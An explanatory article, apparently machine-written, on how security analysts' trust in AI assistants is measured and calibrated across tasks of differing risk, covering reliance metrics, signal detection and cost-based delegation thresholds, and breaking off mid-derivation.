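# Calibrating trust in AI assistants when tasks differ in risk: measurement, delegation thresholds and the evidence from security analysts

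## What it means to trust an AI assistant with a task

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an automated system matches the system's reliability. Much of the early research concerned aircraft, ships and industrial plants, where crews sometimes followed a faulty autopilot and sometimes switched off equipment that worked. The same problem now arises with AI assistants built on large language models, which can answer questions, draft documents and, with the right permissions, operate other software. Users have to decide which tasks to hand over, which results to check and which tasks to do themselves. Those decisions depend on the harm an error could do as well as the assistant's reliability, since a mistake can waste a few minutes or stop a business for a day, depending on the task.

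The problem is especially clear in security work. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and responds to attacks. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American research non-profit MITRE, describes it as the operational focal point for incident detection. Monitoring software raises an alert when it detects a possible sign of an attack, such as a login from an unusual country. An analyst then triages the alert, making a first judgement about whether to close it or escalate it for deeper investigation. If an attack is under way, the team contains it by stopping its spread, for instance by cutting a machine off from the network. Many centres divide this work into tiers. *14 Security Operations SOC*, an online guide, describes a model in which Tier 1 analysts monitor and triage,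 Tier 2 analysts investigate and handle incidents, and Tier 3 analysts lead the response to complex ones.

These teams want help because they receive so many alerts. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, cite a global study in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. They also write that up to 99% of alerts can be false positives, harmless events that the software flags as attacks, but elsewhere in the article they give the maximum as 80%. Both figures are upper limits from other publications, so neither is a typical rate.

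### Three proposals on one shift

On a hypothetical night shift, a Tier 1 analyst receives three proposals from an AI assistant within an hour. The first is to close an alert as a duplicate of one that a colleague is already investigating, the second is to block an internet address that appears on a list of known malicious addresses, and the third is to isolate the production server that handles the company's online orders. The analyst approves the first two at a glance but hesitates over the server. Mohsin and colleagues list blocking addresses and isolating machines among the actions that SOC tools already carry out with minimal human input.

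The two quick approvals are examples of reliance, a behaviour that a log can record. Trust is an attitude, here the analyst's view of how well the assistant judges such cases. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, here how often the assistant is right about duplicates, addresses and servers, and it does not depend on what the analyst thinks.

The standard account of these distinctions is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Because the definition requires vulnerability, an analyst who loses nothing when the assistant errs has no need to trust it.

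Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, whereas other researchers had defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the state of vulnerability itself. Their reason was practical. They drew on a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere, because workload and self-confidence also affect what operators do, and some operators trust a system but have no time to engage it. A definition that equated trust with behaviour would not distinguish a night-shift analyst who approved a block out of confidence from one who approved it because forty other alerts were waiting. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same distinction between trust and reliance for current AI systems. It notes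 that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, so the two need separate measures.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. On a graph of trust against capability, good calibration lies on the diagonal. Points above the line are overtrust, and points below it are what they call distrust. Undertrust is the plainer word, since a person may trust too little without suspecting anything.

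Resolution is how much trust changes when reliability changes. Suppose an assistant is right 60% of the time on one kind of task and 99% on another, and an analyst expects 90% on the first and 95% on the second. The analyst has ranked the tasks correctly, but the resolution is poor because trust differs by only five points when reliability differs by 39.

Specificity is how closely a person's trust is matched to particular functions of a system or to particular times. A person with high functional specificity trusts particular functions to different degrees, instead of having one level of trust for the whole system. A person with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as the system's reliability changes. For example, an assistant that judged server alerts well all week may judge them badly after midnight because a log feed has failed, and an analyst with high temporal specificity trusts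 it less until the feed is restored.

Low functional specificity does most harm when tasks differ in risk, and some invented figures show why. Over a month, an assistant makes 1,000 proposals:

| Proposed action | Proposals | Correct | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a duplicate alert | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Block a malicious address | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Isolate a production server | 20 | 12 | 60% |
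| All | 1,000 | 979 | 97.9% |

An analyst who expects the assistant to be right 98 times in 100 is almost perfectly calibrated overall but overtrusts it on isolation by 38 points. If every error causes one unit of loss, the eight wrong isolations account for 8 of the month's 21 units. If a wrong isolation causes a hundred units of loss and every other error still causes one, isolations account for 800 of 813 units. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases. It mostly reflects performance on duplicates, which make up most of the work, so it is very little help in identifying where the losses occur.

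The analyst needs some basis for trusting the assistant with one task and not another. Lee and See name three kinds of information on which trust can rest: performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They expect trust that rests only on performance to be more fragile than trust that also rests on an understanding of purpose. They add that trusting each part of a system to a different degree, which they call functional specificity, may require separate information about each part. This is harder with a language-model assistant than with an autopilot that has labelled modes, because the assistant gives every kind of answer in the same text box and in much the same tone. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that current models are prone to overconfidence even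 when they are wrong, so the assistant's own certainty is a poor guide.

### Misuse and disuse

Poorly calibrated trust tends to affect behaviour in two main ways, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of their benefits.

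False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignored the base rate, meaning how often the dangerous event occurs. If 10 of 10,000 events are attacks, a detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events will raise nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly eleven in twelve alerts are false. An analyst who learns from experience to skip the detector's alerts will also skip the nine that are correct.

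Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Analysts on shift do not choose the length of the queue or the detector's settings, so some of what looks like their bad judgement stems from decisions made by others.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias and complacency are both forms of misuse that people often confuse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other evidence. Complacency is insufficient monitoring of a system that a person assumes to be working. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish them by the type of automation error: automation bias appears when advice is wrong, and complacency when it is missing.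 They studied the first failure after people had repeatedly seen the automation work correctly, which is when either habit is likely to go unnoticed.

An analyst on the night shift would show automation bias by approving the assistant's recommendation to isolate a server without opening the log, which shows that the suspicious traffic was a scheduled backup. The analyst would show complacency if the assistant failed to flag a second machine that an attacker had entered and the analyst, busy elsewhere, did not look at it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, finds that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Analysts in a SOC ordinarily work under these conditions. The review treats both phenomena within one model of attention, so they are less distinct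 than their definitions suggest.

The difference still matters in practice. A centre can counter automation bias by putting the evidence next to the recommendation, but that doesn't help when the assistant makes no recommendation. To catch missing advice, somebody has to check a sample of the events on which the assistant gave none.

Screening out trusting people may not reduce complacency. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability was constant. People who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, though they say this needs more study.

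### What makes a task critical

Writers on delegation use the word "critical" in different senses. Tomašev and colleagues define criticality narrowly, as the importance of a task and the severity of the consequences if it goes wrong, and list reversibility and verifiability (how hard it is to validate the result) as separate characteristics. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, varied its tasks by severity, reversibility and privacy exposure. Its low-stakes baseline was searching a folder for a payment deadline, while another task, sending an email to a professor, could not be undone.

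For the analyst, the risk of trusting the assistant with a task depends mostly on four things: how large the loss could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how much time is available, and whether anyone would notice an error. The three proposals differ on all four.

| Proposed action | Loss if wrong | Reversible? | Time available | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a duplicate alert | Usually trivial; large if the alert was a separate attack | Yes, by reopening it | Often hours | Probably not |
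| Block a malicious address | Usually small; larger if a legitimate service shares the address | Yes, in minutes | Minutes to hours | Once users complain |
| Isolate a production server | Lost orders from the first minute | The connection, yes; the orders, no | Minutes, if an attack is spreading | Almost at once |

Isolating a machine causes the most obvious loss. Red Canary, a security vendor, writes that isolation can significantly affect network operations and that every organisation has to weigh this disruption against the type of incident, although the same page advertises a platform that isolates machines without human intervention. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave similar advice in the second revision of its incident guide. According to the summary in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61*, the institute told teams to choose a containment strategy using criteria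 that included the potential damage, the need to keep services available and the time the strategy takes. The institute replaced that revision in 2025, according to Portland State University's *Incident Response*, but teams still face the trade-off between damage and availability.

Time pressure complicates the usual advice to check more when the stakes are high. Mohsin and colleagues stress that attackers can move faster than analysts react. During a ransomware attack, a ten-minute delay for verification may do more harm than an unnecessary outage. Anyone deciding how much to check therefore has to weigh the loss from a wrong action against the loss from a late one.

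The last column of the table shows how mistakes come to light. People notice a wrong isolation quickly because the orders stop. A wrongly closed alert goes unnoticed until the attack does its damage, perhaps weeks later, and by then few people will connect the two. The analyst therefore gets quick correction on isolation, which the assistant rarely proposes, and almost none on closing alerts, which it proposes by the hundred. Overtrust can last longest on closing alerts because the task looks safest and its errors are so rarely traced back.

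### Why stakes raise the bar and leave reliability alone

An assistant that correctly judges whether to isolate a server 95 times in 100 is equally reliable whether the server holds a lunch menu or hospital records. But its five errors do more harm when the stakes are higher, so a sensible person should require greater reliability before letting it act alone. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams of people and AI systems, likewise grants less autonomy for the same proven capability when an error would have more serious consequences.

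An analyst who leaves isolation to humans therefore does not necessarily undertrust the assistant. The analyst may believe, correctly, that it is right 95% of the time, but require 99.9% before delegating that task. Delegating less on dangerous tasks does not by itself show a lack of trust, because people may require higher accuracy for those tasks.

In practice, an assistant's reliability can still fall as the stakes rise. Costly attacks may be subtle, and Mohsin and colleagues write that AI tools lack the context to recognise subtle attacks. Where costly attacks are subtle, the assistant is less reliable on high-stakes cases because they are harder, so a person should trust it less on those cases as well as require greater reliability before delegating them.

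High-stakes actions also tend to be rare, so there is less evidence about them. *HAIF* rates a system as unproven on any type of task it has never performed, whatever its general capabilities, and raises that rating only on evidence gathered at lower levels of autonomy. Even if an assistant has proposed 40 isolations and all were right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. A centre that requires 99.9% accuracy would need roughly 3,000 correct isolations in a row to demonstrate it, and few organisations will ever isolate that many production servers.

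## How overtrust and undertrust are measured

To show that an analyst's trust is calibrated, researchers must measure both how reliable the assistant is on a task and how much the analyst trusts it on that task. Measuring reliability requires cases with known answers, which are seldom available for rare tasks such as isolating servers. Trust is an attitude, so researchers can only ask people about it or infer it from how people use the assistant's advice. Neither method captures trust fully, and two measures of the same person's trust can give opposite results.

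### Questionnaires

A trust questionnaire asks people how strongly they agree with statements about a system. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) gave 200 people an AI's help in telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, then asked the participants to rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI." The four ratings tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.89), so the items seem to measure a single attitude.

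An average rating of 4.4 doesn't show whether that attitude fits the system, because it doesn't correspond to any level of reliability. It could be too high for an assistant that is right 60% of the time and too low for one that is right 99% of the time. Such a questionnaire can show that one group trusts an AI more than another does, but not which group overtrusts it. Asking people how many times in 100 they expect the assistant to be right avoids this problem, because the answer has the same unit as reliability. Asking separately about duplicates, addresses and servers would also capture functional specificity, which a single overall rating hides.

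Self-reports predict behaviour only moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so these statements accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The figure was about 7% for how often people used the AI's explanations in their decisions. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations switched to correct advice more often than the control group did, but the two groups' average trust ratings were nearly identical, at 4.40 and 4.45.

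### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Behavioural measures begin with counts. Suppose an analyst classifies each of 200 alerts as harmless or a possible attack, first alone and then with the assistant's verdict on the screen. The analyst's first answer matches the assistant's on 140 alerts, and both are wrong about 10 of these. On the other 60, the assistant is right 40 times and the analyst 20 times. The analyst then switches to the assistant's answer in 30 of the 40 cases where the assistant is right and in 8 of the 20 where it is wrong.

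The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice, here 178 of 200, or 89%. The analyst had already reached 140 of those 178 answers alone, so the high fraction is not evidence of heavy reliance. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the person changes an answer after seeing the advice, here 38 of 200, or 19%. It excludes answers that already matched the advice, so it is a closer measure of the assistant's influence.

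Neither rate depends on whether the advice was right. Agreement would still be 89% and switching 19% if the analyst had switched in all 20 cases where the assistant was wrong and in only 18 of the 40 where it was right.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

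An analyst who puts the probability of an attack at 30%, sees the assistant's figure of 80% and settles on 45% has moved 15 of the 50 points towards the assistant's figure, a weight of advice of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that weight of advice extends to answers on a continuous scale, while agreement and switching do not.

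The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. If the assistant had said 31%, a revision from 30% to 33% would give a weight of 3. The weight also doesn't show whether the analyst revised the estimate by the right amount. A weight of 0.3 is too low if the assistant's estimates are usually much better than the analyst's, and too high if they are usually much worse.

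### Two answers and two ratios

In the two-step design, people answer alone, see the advice and then answer again. The design comes from research on human advice, where the decision-maker is called the judge and the source of advice is called the advisor. Schemmer and colleagues used this design to define two ratios that take into account whether the advice was correct.

Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would take good advice whenever they needed it and resist all bad advice.

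For the analyst with 200 alerts, relative AI reliance is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60. The table shows where those numbers come from, and its fourth column shows the older way of counting, which ignores the first answer. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | The two ratios | Alerts in the example |
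|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | 130 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out | 0 |
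| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | 10 |

The analyst made ten errors of under-reliance and eight of over-reliance, so by a plain count under-reliance is the larger problem. But suppose that in every disagreement the analyst wanted to escalate the alert and the assistant recommended closing it. Each under-reliance error is then a needless investigation, and each over-reliance error is a missed attack. If the harm of a needless investigation is weighted at 1 and that of a missed attack at 10, the totals are 10 for under-reliance and 80 for over-reliance. Over-reliance is now eight times as harmful, although the analyst's behaviour is the same.

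Reporting the ratios separately is useful because they can move in opposite directions, in which case a single combined score could show little change. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but with lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

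The ratios need many cases of wrong advice, and a good assistant produces few. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right on about 86% of all reviews, but they chose each participant's 16 reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them. This gave them enough errors to study but made the assistant much less accurate than the original model. Even then, participants were right on their own only about 55% of the time, so each person's relative self-reliance was calculated from roughly four cases, and changing one answer would move the score by about 25 points. The ratios therefore describe groups much better than individuals. A security centre that wanted to estimate its own losses would also have to apply the ratios to its own mix of disagreements, because the experiment's error counts depend on which cases the researchers chose.

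### Cases in which the person and the AI agree

The ratios leave out 140 of the 200 alerts because the analyst's first answer matched the advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because, when a person keeps an answer that matches the advice, the record doesn't show whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), a study of disease screening, draws the same conclusion.

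The exclusion is sound as a rule about what researchers can infer, but it removes the ten alerts that the analyst and the assistant both got wrong. In a SOC, these can be the most dangerous alerts, because if both judge an attack harmless, the analyst closes the alert and nobody looks at it again. The traditional view counts these ten as over-reliance, which is also doubtful, since the analyst would have made the same errors alone. To find such alerts, a centre has to give a sample of closed alerts to a second analyst who has seen neither verdict.

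Advice that matches a person's initial answer can also influence them without changing that answer. An analyst who was unsure about an alert may become confident when the assistant agrees, and so skip a check that would have exposed that both were wrong. The two ratios cannot reveal this effect, but Schemmer and colleagues asked for confidence ratings before and after the advice, which could.

### Sensitivity and bias

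A person who always switches has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and a person who never switches has the reverse. If a person switches at random, the two ratios add up to 1 on average, however often they switch. A total clearly above 1 is therefore a sign that the person can tell right advice from wrong. The analyst's total is 1.35.

In Schemmer and colleagues' control group, relative self-reliance was 71.87%, which they took as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 29.59%, so participants switched to the AI's advice in about 30% of the cases where they should have and about 28% of the cases where they should not have. With standard errors of about three points, this difference is little evidence that participants could recognise wrong advice. A general reluctance to switch explains the figures just as well.

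Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study tasks such as watching a radar screen, distinguishes the two things this example mixes. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell two kinds of event apart. Bias is how readily the person gives one response rather than the other, regardless of which event occurred. When the response is following advice, the hit rate is the share of right advice the person follows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they follow. For disagreements in the two-step design, the hit rate is relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus relative self-reliance.

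The usual formulas convert each rate into a z-score, its position on a normal curve in standard deviations from the middle:

sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The analyst's rates of 0.75 and 0.40 give a sensitivity of 0.93 and a bias of −0.21, where the minus sign means a tendency to follow the assistant. A more sceptical colleague who follows right advice in 60% of cases and wrong advice in 25% would have the same sensitivity but a bias of +0.21. On the same 60 disagreements, the colleague would make 16 needless investigations and miss 5 attacks, for a total loss of 66 units, compared with 90 for the first analyst. The two are equally good at recognising bad advice, but the colleague's scepticism is better suited to a task in which missed attacks are serious.

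*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no measurable difference between their effect on following right advice and their effect on following wrong advice. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a shift in bias than a gain in sensitivity. If people become more willing to follow advice in general, their overall score will rise whenever the advice is right more often than wrong.

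These formulas assume that people's impressions of right and wrong advice are normally distributed with equal variance. They fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which often happens when each person sees only a handful of cases. They also do not show how much sensitivity was possible. If the assistant's errors had no visible pattern, even a perfect analyst could not have distinguished them from correct advice.

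### Loss from relying wrongly and loss from judging wrongly

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They wanted to resolve a contradiction in earlier research. People working with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the AI too rarely. Yet when researchers sort the errors case by case, they find that people mostly erred by accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as following the AI too much.

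The framework begins with the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. For the analyst this is 38 of 60, or 63%. The framework then compares the person's score with three other scores. Calculating these requires knowing something about how the AI's reliability varies from case to case. Suppose 40 of the 60 disagreements concern routine alerts, where the assistant is right 90% of the time, and 20 concern an unfamiliar system, where the assistant is right 20% of the time.

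| Score | How the choice is made in each disagreement | Right answers out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the party that is better on average, here the assistant | 40 |
| Benchmark | Follow whichever party is more likely to be right in that case | 52 |
| Benchmark at the analyst's reliance level | Follow the assistant exactly 38 times, choosing the most promising cases | 50.4 |
| Actual score | The analyst's own choices | 42 |

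The gap between baseline and benchmark, here 12 answers, is the most that case-by-case judgement could add. Guo and colleagues use this gap as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at the person's reliance level) ÷ gap

discrimination loss = (benchmark at the person's reliance level − actual score) ÷ gap

The analyst's reliance loss is 1.6 ÷ 12, or 0.13, and the discrimination loss is 8.4 ÷ 12, or 0.70. The analyst follows the assistant about as often as the ideal decision-maker would (38 times against 40) but in the wrong cases. The analyst could therefore improve a lot by learning that the assistant is unreliable on the unfamiliar system, whereas general advice to trust it more, or to trust it less, would help very little.

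Guo and colleagues use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance only for following the AI more or less often than the ideal decision-maker does. By that definition the analyst slightly under-relies, even though eight of the analyst's errors count as over-reliance when each case is judged separately. Measuring how often people follow the AI separately from which cases they follow it in resolves the contradiction in the earlier research.

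The framework accepts any rule for valuing outcomes, so the scores need not be counts of right answers. The choice of rule makes a large difference if each missed attack counts as a loss of 10 and each needless investigation as a loss of 1. Closing the 40 routine alerts would miss four attacks, for a loss of 40, whereas investigating all of them would mean 36 needless investigations, for a loss of 36. The ideal decision-maker would now investigate everything and never follow the assistant's advice to close, for a total loss of 40 across the 60 disagreements. The analyst's errors add up to a loss of 90. The ideal reliance level has dropped from 67% to zero, although the assistant is as reliable as before. The gap between baseline and benchmark is also zero in this case, so the two loss ratios are undefined and only the losses themselves are informative.

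Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from also using the participants' answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI together can outperform either alone. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI of similar ability. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the performance they lost came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

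One weakness of the framework is that its benchmark depends on how likely the AI is to be right in each case, which researchers cannot observe directly when every case is a different text. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the recorded outcomes as the true probabilities. This gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight and can count some unavoidable errors as discrimination loss. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower benchmark, and reached the same conclusions. They also acknowledge that the method covers only a choice between two recommendations, and that steps to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

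### How asking for a first answer changes behaviour

The two ratios and Guo and colleagues' framework require people to give an answer before they see the advice, and answering first may affect how they treat that advice. Someone who has committed to an answer may examine the advice more critically, or may stubbornly defend the answer. People who see the advice together with the question may never form a view of their own.

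The third reanalysis by Guo and colleagues covers an experiment in which Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some people saw the AI's recommendation from the start, and others saw it only after making their own prediction. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that reliance loss was lower when people predicted first, while discrimination loss was slightly higher. In that experiment, the measuring procedure of asking for a prediction first appears to have brought people closer to the right overall level of reliance without helping them pick the right cases in which to rely on the AI.

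A first answer may also reflect earlier advice. In von Felten and colleagues' study, 46 people judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from an AI. In one condition, the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases. After registering their plan, the researchers noticed that repeated use of the AI could shift people's answers before they saw its advice, so they added trial order to their analysis. The problem would be greater in a SOC, where an analyst may have worked with the same assistant for a year. If the analyst has picked up the assistant's tendencies, the two will agree more often, and the ratios will leave out the cases in which its influence is strongest.

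Analysts at work often see the assistant's verdict as soon as they open an alert. The two-step design may therefore overstate how independent people are in ordinary use. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning some analysts to answer before seeing the advice and others to see it immediately, then comparing both groups' final answers with the truth.

### Which measures studies use

Most of the evidence comes from the two-step design all the same. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, most of them from 2023 to 2025, and found that 20 used it, while four showed advice and question together, often as part of a project with several experiments. Their counts show how varied the measures are:

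| Measure | Studies, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final decision | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy when the first answer and the advice differ | 5 |

Twenty of the studies also collected self-reports, most often of confidence (eight studies), while fewer used trust scales. Raees and Papangelis conclude that there is still limited consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance, and that high trust or confidence ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Over-reliance appears in more studies than under-reliance, so the literature is better suited to detecting people who accept too much than people who reject too much.

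Measurement is probably more uneven than these counts suggest, because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Two experiments can report different amounts of over-reliance even if their participants behaved identically, because the measures label the same behaviour differently. When the person, the advice and the final answer are all wrong, for example, the traditional view counts this as over-reliance, but the two ratios leave it out. A third approach, which Raees and Papangelis found in two studies and call the dominance view, classifies all eight combinations by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful.

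Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures fit language-model assistants poorly. Measures of agreement and switching require a single recommendation with a known right answer. An assistant investigating an alert may instead produce, after several rounds of questions, a page of text with accurate facts, a weak inference and a hedged conclusion. It is unclear whether an analyst who accepts the facts but rejects the conclusion has relied on the assistant. The assistant may also have influenced the analyst earlier, when its first reply shaped the next question.

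For such cases they propose measuring how much of the assistant's text survives in the person's final version, recording how adoption changes over a conversation, and tracking whether people check the sources. They also suggest controlled studies with planted errors, in which researchers plot how often people rely on the output against how often it is correct. This plot resembles Lee and See's graph of trust against capability, but uses behaviour instead of attitude. A SOC could easily log whether an analyst opened the underlying evidence before approving, though the log would not show whether the analyst understood it.

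### Whether good outcomes prove that trust was calibrated

Every measure of trust or reliance has gaps, but looking only at results can also mislead. Schemmer and colleagues come close to doing this when they define reliance as appropriate if the person and the AI perform better together than either would alone. Judged by accuracy, the analyst with 200 alerts meets this definition. The final answers were right for 172 alerts (86%), compared with about 150 (75%) for the analyst alone and about 170 (85%) for the assistant alone. But the errors in the 60 disagreements led to a loss of 90 units, more than twice the 40 units that an analyst who ignored the assistant would have lost. The definition allows for other measures of performance, and if losses are used instead of accuracy, the same analyst's reliance does not count as appropriate.

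Improvement over the person's own performance is even weaker evidence. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) discusses studies in which explanations helped people make better decisions, but the AI alone would have done better. The AI in these studies was far more accurate than the participants, so the gains may have come from blind trust. Similarly, an analyst who blindly approved all 1,000 proposals in the earlier example would be right 979 times.

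Outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone is harder to achieve through blind trust, but it does not require calibrated trust. Fok gives the example of an AI that states whether a maze has a way through and highlights the path. The person can check the answer by tracing the path, and so can catch mistakes without having any opinion about the AI's reliability. Similarly, a security analyst can check an assistant's answer when it points to the log entry proving that suspicious traffic was a scheduled backup. Good results in such cases show that checking was easy and effective, but they don't show how far the analyst would trust the assistant on a task with no such proof.

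Single outcomes also depend on both judgement and luck. Fok distinguishes outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance. Guo and colleagues explain that the first is judged by whether the advice turned out to be correct, and the second by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and an analyst 80%. An analyst who blocks an address on the assistant's advice has followed a sound strategy, even in the one case in twenty where the block is a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues want to judge reliance on language models by whether users achieve their goals, which makes sense for open-ended work with no single right answer. However, if that standard were applied to one case at a time, the mistaken block would count as over-reliance.

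Bad results can also mislead. Schemmer and colleagues note that if an AI's errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is always to follow whichever party is more accurate on average. When that party is the AI, an ideal decision-maker would accept every piece of wrong advice and have a relative self-reliance of zero. Their trust could be perfectly calibrated but would look like extreme overtrust by that ratio.

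The direct way to test calibration is to record how well people expect the assistant to perform before anyone knows the result. A centre could ask analysts how often they expect the assistant to be right on each type of proposal, then compare their answers with a reviewed sample of its work. The sample has to include closed alerts, because errors in them can otherwise stay hidden for weeks.

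## Deriving a delegation threshold from the cost of errors

A security centre that knows how often its assistant is right still has to decide how reliable the assistant must be to act unchecked. The usual method is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. For alerts, this method gives the escalation threshold, the probability of a real attack above which someone should investigate further. For the assistant, it gives the delegation threshold, the reliability above which letting the assistant act has a lower expected cost than checking its work.

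### When to escalate an alert

Let q be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Closing the alert does harm only if it is an attack, so the expected cost is q × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Escalating wastes effort only if the alert is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Escalating is cheaper when

(1 − q) × C_FP < q × C_FN

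and solving for q gives the threshold

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In a simulation in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026), a needless investigation costs 1 and a missed attack costs 10. With these costs, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, and escalating an alert has a lower expected cost than closing it when the probability of an attack is above that. An alert with a 15% chance of being an attack is probably harmless, but closing it has an expected cost of 1.5, compared with 0.85 for escalating it. Similarly, Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

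Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A widely used cost table for German bank loans assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted, although refusing affects the bank's cash the same way in both cases. A similar mistake is easy to make with the formula for t*, because an investigation takes an analyst's time even when the attack is real. If investigating costs 1 in both cases, the threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/10. The correction is small here, but with costs of 1 and 2 it would raise the threshold from 1/3 to 1/2.

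The escalation threshold determines what should happen to an alert, whoever makes the decision. Whether the assistant may decide alone depends instead on how often it is right and how much a check would cost.

### When to let the assistant act alone

Suppose the assistant proposes an action, and the centre can either let it act or have an analyst review the proposal first. The comparison needs four quantities:

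- p, the probability that the assistant is right on this task
- L, the average loss from an error
- r, the cost of a review, including any harm from the delay
- m, the share of the assistant's errors that the reviewer misses

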